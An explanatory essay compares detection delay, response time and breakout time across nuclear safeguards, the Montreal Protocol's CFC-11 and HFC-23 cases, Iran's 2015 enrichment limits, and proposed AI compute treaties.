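# Detection delay and breakout time in nuclear, ozone and AI agreements

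## Detection delay, response time and breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to produce the material for a nuclear weapon after deciding to break its promises. Governments care about it because agreements to restrict a dangerous activity seldom make cheating impossible. At best, the other parties can hope to detect cheating and respond before the violator benefits, so a lot depends on how quickly they can act compared with the violator. The same comparison applies to agreements about industrial chemicals or computing.

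It needs three durations. Detection delay runs from the start of a violation to the moment when another party, or an international inspectorate, has convincing evidence of it. Response time runs from that evidence to an action that stops the violation or cancels its benefit. Breakout time, in a sense wide enough to cover more than bombs, runs from the start of the violation to the result that the agreement exists to prevent. The warning margin is what remains when one subtracts the other parties' time from the violator's:

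warning margin = breakout time − detection delay − response time

Suppose that a country has promised not to build a certain weapon and would need ten months to build one. Inspectors have convincing evidence after four months, and other governments take three more to agree on a response and carry it out. The margin is 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 months. If the country hides its work better and the evidence takes eight months, inspectors still detect the work two months before the weapon is finished. But the margin is now 10 − 8 − 3 = −1, so the response comes a month after the weapon is finished. Negotiators can increase the margin by limiting equipment so that the work takes longer, inspecting more often, or settling the penalties in advance. A month gained by any of these methods adds the same amount to the margin, though the methods may differ greatly in difficulty.

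### What the agreements restrain

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Countries agreed to phase out CFC production and consumption by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones, with a few exempted uses. The limits apply to what countries make and trade, so leaks from old foam are legal. A violation has no endpoint comparable to a finished bomb, because the damage grows with every tonne and the violator profits from the first sale. Breakout time can therefore only mean the time needed to do some stated amount of harm.

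The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, restrains the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to help others get one. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, which are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But the treaty also protects peaceful nuclear energy, and a centrifuge that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that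 sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to a few per cent for most reactors and over 90% for weapons. The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers, which the United States left in 2018, therefore added limits on Iran's centrifuges, its level of enrichment and its stock of enriched uranium, to keep breakout time at a year or more.

No treaty in force limits how powerful an artificial intelligence (AI) system a country or company may build. Most proposed treaties would restrict the training of the largest models, either by banning it above a set amount of computation or by allowing it only under supervision. Some would also require governments to register large data centres, which house thousands of AI chips, and open them to inspectors. The outcome such a treaty would aim to prevent is harder to define than a nuclear bomb. One candidate is a decisive advantage, a lead so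 large that the other parties can no longer undo it or protect themselves from it. Another is a system that its own developers cannot control.

Developers train a model by running a very large amount of text or other data through a network of simple calculations, comparing the output with the one they wanted, and slightly adjusting the numbers inside the network to bring the next output closer. After many repetitions, they have a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. The computing work used to train or run a model is called compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand H100s at full speed would perform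 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little under four months. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents so that they can add up mixed collections.

Breakout time for enrichment can be calculated the same way. Enrichment is measured in separative work units (SWU), and a plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can perform in a year. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published shortly before the 2015 deal, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated that Iran would need six to seven months to enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon. This takes about 5,000 SWU, and Iran had some 9,000 centrifuges running, each performing at most about 1 SWU a year. For AI, capacity is just as easy to state, but nobody knows how much compute a decisive advantage would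 take.

### Where the clocks start and stop

Sources often define these terms with different start and end points. Heinonen's breakout time ends when the state has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 27 kg, but has not yet built the weapon. That amount contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's conversion time begins about where Heinonen's breakout time ends. It is the time needed to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb, excluding transport and assembly. An estimate of the full path to a weapon has to include both times.

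The end point is also disputed. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the significant quantity is far too large. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), he estimated that a state with low technical skill would need 16 kg of highly enriched uranium for a 20-kiloton weapon, and a highly skilled state 5 kg. If he is right, every breakout time based on the 25 kg significant quantity is too long.

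The IAEA has changed its definition of "detection time". The 2001 edition of its glossary defined it as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion of material and its detection, which makes it a standard for inspectors. The 2022 edition defines it as an estimate of the time available for detection, for instance from the diversion until the state completes its path to bomb material. This time depends on the violator. Detection delay, as defined above, is the time that detection takes, so it differs from both.

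When a violation starts depends on whether the site is declared. At a declared plant or data centre, which the parties know about and may inspect, it starts when the operator diverts material or exceeds a limit. At a hidden site it can start much earlier. The IAEA's definition of an undeclared facility can include one still under construction, if the state had a duty to report it. The breakout time of a hidden enrichment plant can therefore include the months or years spent building it, when the other parties have a chance to find it.

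Detection delay ends when there is convincing evidence, meaning evidence that would satisfy a careful government or inspectorate that the violation is real. Suspicion comes earlier, when somebody sees a sign that may have an innocent explanation. Heinonen's account of the Iranian plants shows how long it can take to get from suspicion to convincing evidence. If Iran enriched openly beyond the limits, inspectors would know within two weeks at worst. If it tried to conceal the work, they would depend on laboratory analysis of samples from the plant and would wait at least two months for results. A suspicious result would then call for new samples and for explanations from Iran, which he thought would take at least another month.

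Inspectors have good reason not to treat the first odd reading as proof, because honest accounts can also trigger alarms. The 2001 glossary puts the acceptable probability of a false alarm in a statistical test of nuclear accounts at 5% or less. At 5%, a hundred tests of honest accounts would produce about five alarms.

Governments often keep a discovery secret while they protect an informant or prepare a response, so public disclosure may come long after they have convincing evidence. Dating detection from the disclosure overstates the detection delay and understates the response time by the same amount. This error does not affect the warning margin, which depends only on the sum of the two, but it makes a political failure look like a surveillance failure.

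### Timely warning

Nuclear planners wanted detection to leave time to act as early as 1946. That year the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, aimed to keep every state two to three years away from a weapon. It argued that inspection alone probably could not do this. The plan relied partly on making plutonium unsuitable for weapons by leaving it longer in the reactor, but such plutonium later proved usable in bombs.

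Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, revived the point in the 1970s as "timely warning". In a 1976 essay he argued that the rules of nuclear trade allowed countries to come within hours of a bomb without breaking any promise, since they could lawfully stockpile plutonium for civilian use. An inspector could confirm that no plutonium was missing and still give no warning. Wohlstetter concluded that inspection cannot effectively safeguard material so close to use in a weapon, and that suppliers should keep it from states without nuclear arms. He wanted to lengthen breakout time because he saw no way to shorten detection delay enough. His wife, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, saw the same danger in India. The head of India's atomic programme had said before his death in early 1966 that the country could make a bomb in eighteen months, and by that spring some Indians were claiming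 six months. India tested a device in 1974. The US Congress wrote timely warning into its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978.

The IAEA had meanwhile taken the other approach, pacing its inspections by how quickly each material could be made into a bomb. The objective in its 1972 model agreement for NPT members is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but the text gives no number for "timely". A group of expert advisers supplied one in 1977, and Cochran reports that the agency accepted it as a provisional guideline for planning inspections, not as a requirement.

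The advisers based detection time on conversion time. The IAEA assumes that the state already has the workshops it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute metals, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Under the 2001 glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time on these assumptions, and the resulting timeliness goals govern how often inspectors visit. The 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times and still ties the frequency of most routine inspections to timeliness goals.

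| Material diverted | Conversion time (2001 and 2022 editions) | Timeliness goal (2001 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals were never uniform in practice. The IAEA may apply longer ones in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear material or activities exist. It drew that conclusion for 75 states in 2024. It now also fits its inspection plan to each state. *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012) described the forty-year-old objective as "now evolving" as a result of this change. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), a Washington think tank, found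 that the agency's guidelines still required minimum timeliness goals but that its annual report no longer included the results.

These goals appear to give too little warning. A state that takes plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished parts in ten days, about twenty days before the inspectors return. In the table's last two rows, the goal equals the longest conversion time, so even a slow violator could finish just as the inspectors arrive, leaving no time for a response. Cochran made this objection in 2005. He thought a conversion time of seven to ten days was realistic because, by his estimate, the Los Alamos laboratory had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He concluded that the one-month goal was too long to catch the conversion, and that even a goal as short as the conversion time would not let the IAEA's staff finish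 a report to their board before the parts were ready. He added that limited money and resistance from member states kept actual inspections below the goals.

Checks can also miss a violation. The 2001 glossary sets the detection probability for accounting checks at 90% for a high level of assurance and 20% for a low level. If each monthly check had an independent 20% chance of catching a diversion (a simplification), three checks would have only a 49% chance of catching it.

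In the IAEA's defense, its conversion times assume a state has everything ready. A real state would first have to build and rehearse in secret, and other governments might notice. The gap in the table is therefore a worst case, though a state with large stocks of plutonium and a competent weapons laboratory could come close to it.

### Stopping a violation and deterring one

The IAEA's model agreement also aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". This partly explains how the agency could accept goals that left so little time to respond. A government that expects exposure within a month may never begin, even if nobody could stop it within that month. In its current glossary, the IAEA calls deterrence essentially impossible to quantify and says only that it should rise with the agency's ability to detect.

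To stop a violation, the other parties need a positive warning margin, but to deter one, they need the would-be violator to believe that discovery is likely and that the penalty, even allowing for its delay, will outweigh the gain. A chemical company that expects a fine larger than its profits has reason to obey the law even if inspectors come two years late, because the fine will be just as easy to collect then. But a state that has finished a bomb can threaten to retaliate, so the other parties may no longer be willing to impose a penalty that looked sufficient when the violation began.

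## CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, 2012 to 2021

Within a few years of the Montreal Protocol's final deadline in 2010, factories in eastern China were illegally making and using CFC-11, but the rest of the world had no convincing evidence until late 2017 or 2018. CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) is a gas that manufacturers used to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. In the 2010s it still supplied a quarter of the chlorine reaching the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the ozone. Atmospheric scientists have since estimated when the breach began, how large it was and when it ended, so the case allows a rough figure for every term in the warning margin.

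### From the ban to the papers of 2021

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. The remaining gas was in existing products, mostly foam, and escaped slowly and legally. Scientists estimate that this stock, which they call the bank, held about 1,420 gigagrams (Gg; 1 Gg is 1,000 tonnes) in 2008. With almost nothing new being added, the bank should have shrunk and its emissions should have fallen each year.

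The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) samples the air at remote sites around the world. After 2012, its scientists saw the concentration of CFC-11 fall only about half as fast as in the decade before. They submitted their analysis to *Nature* in November 2017, and the journal published it on 16 May 2018. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that global emissions rose from 54 ± 3 Gg a year in 2002 to 2012 to 67 ± 3 Gg a year in 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13 ± 5 Gg a year, or 25 ± 13%. The paper concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it, and that the extra gas was coming from eastern Asia.

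Reporters and campaigners found factories within weeks. The *New York Times* reported in June 2018 that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11, partly because it cost less than the legal alternatives. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported the same in July.

Measurements tied the gas to particular provinces a year later. In May 2019, Rigby, Park and colleagues estimated in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* that CFC-11 emissions from eastern mainland China were 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the north-eastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

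By then emissions were already falling, but nobody could show it until two papers appeared in *Nature* in February 2021. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals*, by several of the same scientists, estimated eastern China's emissions at 5.0 ± 1.0 Gg in 2019, compared with 7.2 ± 1.5 Gg a year in 2008–2012. The other, by Montzka and a similar team, found that global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 Gg between 2018 and 2019, to 52 ± 10 Gg.

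If the breach began in 2012 or early 2013, the detection delay was therefore about five years when measured to the NOAA team's submission of its paper, and closer to six when measured to publication. It took over six years to get convincing evidence against one country from air samples alone.

The starting date is less certain than the end. Forecasters had expected the concentration to fall 1.5 to 2 times faster after 2002, as the bank emptied. The rate of decline stayed constant instead, which Montzka and colleagues took as a sign that scientists had misunderstood the sources or the destruction of CFC-11 since the early 2000s. If unreported production explains part of that gap, the breach began earlier and the delay was longer.

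### How scientists infer emissions from air samples

Nobody can meter every factory and old refrigerator that releases CFC-11. Scientists work backwards from the amount in the air. Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so the amount falls unless new emissions replace what is lost. If B is the amount in the air and τ is the average lifetime of the gas there, then

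emissions = yearly change in B + B/τ

One part per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24 Gg. Between 2002 and 2012 the atmosphere held about 245 ppt on average, or 5,900 Gg. With the 57.5-year lifetime that the NOAA team used, ultraviolet light would destroy about 102 Gg a year. But the concentration fell by only 2.1 ppt a year, or about 50 Gg, so emissions of about 52 Gg a year must have made up the difference. This rough estimate is close to the team's 54 Gg, which came from a model with separate boxes for the northern hemisphere, the southern hemisphere and the stratosphere.

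The emissions estimate depends heavily on the assumed lifetime of CFC-11, which is likely between 43 and 67 years. In the calculation above, a lifetime of 43 years gives emissions of about 86 Gg a year, and a lifetime of 67 years gives 37 Gg. The increase after 2012 hardly depends on the lifetime, because the same error affects the figures for both periods and nearly cancels out. Montzka and colleagues found that the whole range of lifetimes added only ±1.5 Gg to the uncertainty of the increase. They could therefore be fairly sure that emissions had risen by about 13 Gg, even though the starting level was quite uncertain.

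A change in the lifetime of CFC-11 would be a bigger problem. Winds carry the gas up to the heights where ultraviolet light destroys it. If they weaken for a few years, less of it breaks down, and its concentration falls more slowly even if emissions stay the same. To test this, the NOAA team ran two detailed atmospheric models with the observed weather of 2000 to 2016. The weather accounted for some of the slowdown, and the true rise in emissions could be as little as half of the simple model's estimate, or about 6 or 7 Gg a year. But when the team held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one, so weather alone could not account for the measurements.

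Two other patterns supported the same conclusion. Most CFC-11 comes from the northern hemisphere and takes about a year to mix into the southern, so a larger gap between the hemispheres usually means larger emissions. The gap grew by 50% after 2012, and in the simulations it grew only when emissions did. The second pattern appeared at Mauna Loa, an observatory in Hawaii that receives air from eastern Asia in autumn. HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, had risen and fallen together there every autumn since 2009. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

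### Why detection took so long

The instruments were sensitive enough to detect the change within a year or two. An extra 13 Gg is about 0.5 ppt, or 0.2% of the CFC-11 in the air, and NOAA could measure the global average for a year to within 0.1 or 0.2 ppt. It collected pairs of flasks about once a week at 12 remote sites and analysed them in Colorado. Most of the delay came from the need to rule out innocent explanations, which a strong El Niño in late 2015 and early 2016 made harder by disturbing the circulation of the stratosphere. The method also has a built-in lag, because the team needed measurements up to the middle of 2018 to calculate emissions for 2017.

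The most obvious innocent explanation was old foam. Many buildings from the 1960s and 1970s contain CFC-11 foam, and demolition releases some of it. In 2008 about 54 Gg escaped from the bank, the 1,420 Gg of CFC-11 still held in foam and other products. That was 3.8% of the bank, and a release of 4.7% would have been enough to explain the 13 Gg rise in annual emissions. Montzka and colleagues rejected this explanation because demolition should raise emissions slowly, and first in developed countries, where builders had used the most foam. Measured emissions from the United States fell between 2008 and 2014. If governments had reported their production honestly, the share of the bank escaping each year would have had to double in about 15 years, with a sharp increase after 2012. Montzka and colleagues also considered CFC-11 produced accidentally in the manufacture of other chemicals, but expected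 the amount to be small.

This was an argument by elimination, which takes longer to become convincing than a sample taken at a factory. The paper gave campaigners a reason to look for more direct evidence, which they obtained within two months of its publication.

Foam also hides new production because foam makers lose only part of the gas while they work and seal the rest into the product, where it can stay for decades. Emissions therefore understate production. In their 2021 paper, Montzka and his team estimated that unreported production had added between 90 and 725 Gg to the bank by the start of 2020. The extra emissions up to 2018 came to roughly 80 Gg (six years at 13 Gg). By these figures, the factories made roughly two to ten times as much CFC-11 as had escaped, so the size of the breach is known less precisely than its effect on the atmosphere.

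NOAA chose sites far from industry and fills its flasks when the wind blows from a clean direction, which gives a good global average but very little information about where a gas comes from. To locate a source, scientists need frequent measurements close enough to catch its plume. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* describes how stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes of CFC-11 that grew after 2012, as polluted air passed overhead. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded nothing similar. The scientists then used weather data to simulate the path of each plume and looked for the pattern of emissions on the ground that best matched the measurements, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

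Gosan and Hateruma had recorded larger spikes for about five years before anyone published what they implied, so part of the delay came from a lack of analysis, which more instruments would not have fixed. But the two stations could detect emissions only from the eastern part of China. The emissions traced there account for 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, which may have come from elsewhere in China or from other regions out of reach of any station. In an article for The Conversation (2019), the scientists said the case had exposed shortcomings in the networks that detect regional emissions, and asked for more stations to find the next violator sooner.

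### How much harm the delay did

Scientists have to use models to estimate how much the extra CFC-11 damaged the ozone layer, because weather changes the size of the ozone hole far more from one year to the next than six years of illegal emissions could. The Antarctic hole was among the smallest in decades in 2025. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), because the ring of winds around the pole was unusually strong.

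The extra 80 Gg of CFC-11 is less than three months of global emissions at the late-1980s rate of about 350 Gg a year. It is about 1.4% of the CFC-11 now in the air, and about half of it will have broken down in 40 years. But the outcome depends heavily on when the emissions stop. If an extra 13 Gg a year continued forever, the surplus in the air would grow until annual losses matched the extra emissions. With an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, that would happen at 13 × 57.5, or about 750 Gg, more than nine times the surplus from six years of emissions.

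When the paper appeared, experts disagreed about how serious the emissions were. The European fluorocarbon industry's technical committee, EFCTC, said the extra emissions added about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery even if they continued at the same level. Ross Salawitch, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Maryland who had no part in the study, told the Associated Press (2018) that continued production would threaten that recovery. In a NOAA release, which Technology Networks republished as *Emissions of an ozone destroying chemical are rising again*, Montzka said he expected minor damage if governments stopped the source soon and a substantial delay to recovery if they did not.

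Dhomse and colleagues (2019), in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, simulated several futures. If every country complied with the treaty, the ozone hole would mostly stop appearing by about 2065. The unexpected emissions up to the time of the study had a small effect. Ten years of unreported production for foam would delay the end of the ozone hole by a few years, because the foam would go on leaking after production stopped, though this estimate has large uncertainties. If total emissions stayed at 67 Gg a year, the delay would be well over a decade.

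The 67 Gg scenario holds total emissions constant. The treaty's plan assumed that leakage from old foam would decline, so illegal production would have to grow each year to replace it. EFCTC assumed a constant 13 Gg on top of a declining total, which is a much milder scenario. Its conclusion still seems too relaxed, because it concerned only emissions, and the gas sealed into new foam was the larger part of the problem.

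The factories stopped early enough that Montzka and his team, in their 2021 paper, thought ozone depletion from the extra emissions would probably be limited if emissions stayed down, even with the enlarged bank of CFC-11.

The WMO (World Meteorological Organization) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 edition projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists an executive summary for the 2026 edition, with the full report due at the end of the year. US scientists already speak of the 2070s for the Antarctic. Legal emissions may account for more of that delay than the illegal use of CFC-11 in foam. The treaty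 exempts CFCs and similar gases that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that these leaks delay recovery by about seven years, with a range of 6 to 11. On these estimates, the exemption did more damage than the illegal emissions, which the parties took six years to notice.

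### Why a slow harm makes a slow alarm tolerable

Each year of illegal CFC-11 emissions does about as much harm as the year before, so detecting them in year six prevents the harm from year seven onward. Most of the harm from a nuclear bomb program, by contrast, comes at the last step, so detection a day later may prevent none of it.

Suppose the parties would accept a small setback to ozone recovery but not a delay of a few years. In the simulations by Dhomse and colleagues, a violator needs about ten years of production to cause a delay that long. Detection took about six years and the response about one, so the warning margin was 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 years. If even a one-year delay had been unacceptable, the breakout time might have been three or four years and the margin about minus three. The calculation is crude, but it shows how much the answer to whether detection was fast enough depends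 on the delay the parties would accept.

The factories profited immediately, so their breakout time was always shorter than the detection delay. Late exposure could still deter the Chinese government, because it must deal with the same treaty partners every year and would lose if cooperation broke down.

The tolerance for delay is also limited, because nobody can remove CFC-11 from the air or cheaply collect it from foam in millions of walls. The response stopped new production but left the enlarged bank of CFC-11 in that foam, so some harm from production in the 2010s will occur in the 2040s.

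### What China and the treaty parties did

China's environment ministry inspected more than a thousand foam makers in the summer of 2018 and reported finding CFC-11 at only about ten of them. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands of tonnes of emissions inferred from air measurements, unless a few large producers or many well-hidden ones supplied most of the CFC-11. The authorities also shut down some illegal production sites and, according to The Conversation, had been finding and closing such sites for several years before 2019. If some of those closures came before 2018, Chinese officials knew of illegal production before foreign scientists did, and no treaty mechanism brought this knowledge to the other parties.

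Emissions from eastern China were back to their earlier level in 2019, roughly a year after the *Nature* paper. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that exposure caused the fall, because China was also tightening its controls on polluting industry in general. The response was probably fast in large part because the violators were private firms breaking Chinese law, and the government had little to gain from them and a reputation to protect. A government that had ordered the production itself would have had reasons to deny the evidence and plenty of time to do so.

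The parties as a group did much less. In November 2018 they asked their scientific and technical panels to report on the unexpected emissions, but they did not formally find China in breach. The treaty's ten-country compliance committee can recommend technical help, a formal caution or the suspension of some treaty rights. It works mainly from the production and trade figures that governments submit. If factories hide their output from their own government, that government can report zero in good faith and the committee will see nothing wrong. The treaty's Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for the phase-out in poorer ones, had earlier paid China to close its CFC plants, which gave the other parties another reason to press for an explanation.

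Confirming that the breach had ended was also slow. Emissions fell in 2019, but the papers documenting the fall appeared only in 2021. Until then, the other parties could not tell from published measurements whether China's response had worked.

### HFC-23 and a mismatch that persisted

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. It traps about 14,800 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century, though it does not harm the ozone layer. Factories can destroy it by burning it at high temperature, but this costs money and brings them no revenue. China and India, which made most of the world's HCFC-22, announced programmes to cut these emissions from 2015. Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required its parties to destroy the gas as far as practicable.

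Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, estimated that the announced cuts should have reduced global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Air samples implied that emissions had instead risen, reaching 15.9 ± 0.9 Gg in 2018, more than in any earlier year. Stanley and colleagues suggested that factories had destroyed less HFC-23 than they reported, or that some HCFC-22 production was unreported.

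The gap between estimated and reported emissions shrank slightly but persisted. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) found that global emissions fell 19%, from a peak of 17.3 ± 0.8 Gg in 2019 to 14.0 ± 0.9 Gg in 2023. The 2023 figure was still five times what countries had reported for 2021. The unexplained emissions, about 11 Gg a year, warm the climate as much as roughly 160 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

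Governments have known of the problem since early 2020 and have asked for more analysis. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) lists the discrepancy among the problems before that year's meeting of the parties. According to the Ozone Secretariat's published text, the meeting asked two expert panels to study it further, including the methods behind the estimates. When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported that the discrepancy was still a cause for concern.

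Scientists took about five years to detect the CFC-11 emissions and about five to detect the HFC-23 emissions, and only the responses differed. All new CFC-11 production was illegal, and journalists could photograph the drums. The duty to destroy HFC-23 applies only "as far as practicable", so a factory can argue that it did its best. HFC-23 also comes from known plants, and a gap between two estimates does not show which plant is responsible or which estimate is wrong. As a result, the response to HFC-23 has already taken more than six years. Delay matters more for HFC-23, which stays in the air for over 200 years, than for CFC-11.

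### Monitoring since 2021

The parties have discussed new regional monitoring stations for years but have not yet built a network of them. In 2025 they asked the Multilateral Fund to consider paying for pilot projects, according to a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat. Regional monitoring was on the agenda again when their working group met in July 2026, and the options included "possible pilot monitoring sites", according to IISD.

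The existing monitoring network has become less secure. At a meeting in 2025, the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of staff and budget cuts at NASA and NOAA, and IISD reported that several governments cautioned against leaving most of the work to one country. Their worry was reasonable, because NOAA's flask samples had revealed the CFC-11 breach. In September 2026, the WMO said the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

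Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found that the country's emissions of CFC-12, another banned gas, have continued to fall, but noted that observations to check this had been lacking since 2020. At the Kigali meeting in November 2026, 14 civil society organisations were still asking governments to deal with gaps in regional monitoring, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. Until governments do so, scientists would probably first see a new illegal source in the global average, then need a year or more to work out which country it was in.

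## Iran's declared enrichment plants under the 2015 nuclear deal

When the United States and five other powers negotiated with Iran, the Americans first chose a breakout time and then looked for limits that would produce it. Their instructions were to lengthen it from weeks to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to a former official of the US nuclear security agency in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*. The countries reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015.

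Iran had two declared enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, and had started building both in secret. Both plants used gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect about 170 of them in a group called a cascade.

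The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the deal, reports in *Understanding the JCPOA* that Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges in July 2015, about 10,200 of them enriching uranium. For the first ten years, the deal allowed Iran to run 5,060, all first-generation IR-1 machines at Natanz. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. Fordow could keep about 1,000 centrifuges but no uranium. Iran had to store the remaining machines and their pipework under IAEA seal.

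### How the one-year figure works out

Breakout time depends on the size of the enriched stock, its enrichment level, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges, as JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, explains. Negotiators could therefore allow more of one in exchange for less of another. The standard formula for the work is

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

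F is the mass of uranium that goes in, P is the mass of enriched product, and W is the mass of depleted uranium left over, which engineers call tails. The shares of uranium-235 in each are f, p and w. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W and F·f = P·p + W·w.

Suppose Iran starts with natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235), enriches it to 90% and leaves 0.4% in the tails. Each kilogram of product needs 288.1 kg of feed and leaves 287.1 kg of tails. The values of V for product, tails and feed are 1.758, 5.473 and 4.869, so

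SWU per kg = 1.758 + 287.1 × 5.473 − 288.1 × 4.869 ≈ 170

A significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. Producing it takes about 4,700 SWU and eight tonnes of natural uranium. If Iran left only 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails, it would need six tonnes of feed but about 5,400 SWU. A state with plenty of uranium and little time would leave more uranium-235 in the tails. Olli Heinonen, the former head of IAEA safeguards, used 5,000 SWU in his Washington Institute fact sheet, which is between these two SWU figures.

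Iran could save some of this work by starting with its permitted stock of enriched uranium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the limit applies to 300 kg of UF6, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. About 203 kg of that is uranium, and the rest is fluorine. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes about 3.9 SWU per kilogram, so the stock represents about 800 SWU of completed work, which leaves about 3,900 SWU.

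The Arms Control Association estimates that the permitted stock of 3.67% uranium is about a quarter of what a bomb needs. Starting from that stock would save only a sixth of the work, because Iran would still have to enrich it to 90%. Most of the work, about 63%, goes into making enough 3.67% uranium for a bomb.

The time needed to produce 3,900 SWU depends on the output of the IR-1, an unreliable centrifuge. Analysts' estimates of that output differ. Heinonen reported 0.75 to 1 SWU a year per centrifuge. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 100,000 SWU a year for 126,500 machines, or 0.79 each. At 0.79 to 0.9 SWU each, 5,060 machines produce 4,000 to 4,600 SWU a year.

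| Output of one IR-1 (SWU a year) | Output of 5,060 machines (SWU a year) | Breakout from natural uranium | Breakout using the 300 kg stock as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3,800 | 15 months | 12 months |
| 0.79 | 4,000 | 14 months | 12 months |
| 0.9 | 4,600 | 12 months | 10 months |
| 1.0 | 5,060 | 11 months | 9 months |

These figures assume ideal cascades and no time lost rearranging them. The official one-year estimate, which included the permitted stock, is consistent with the lower outputs in the table.

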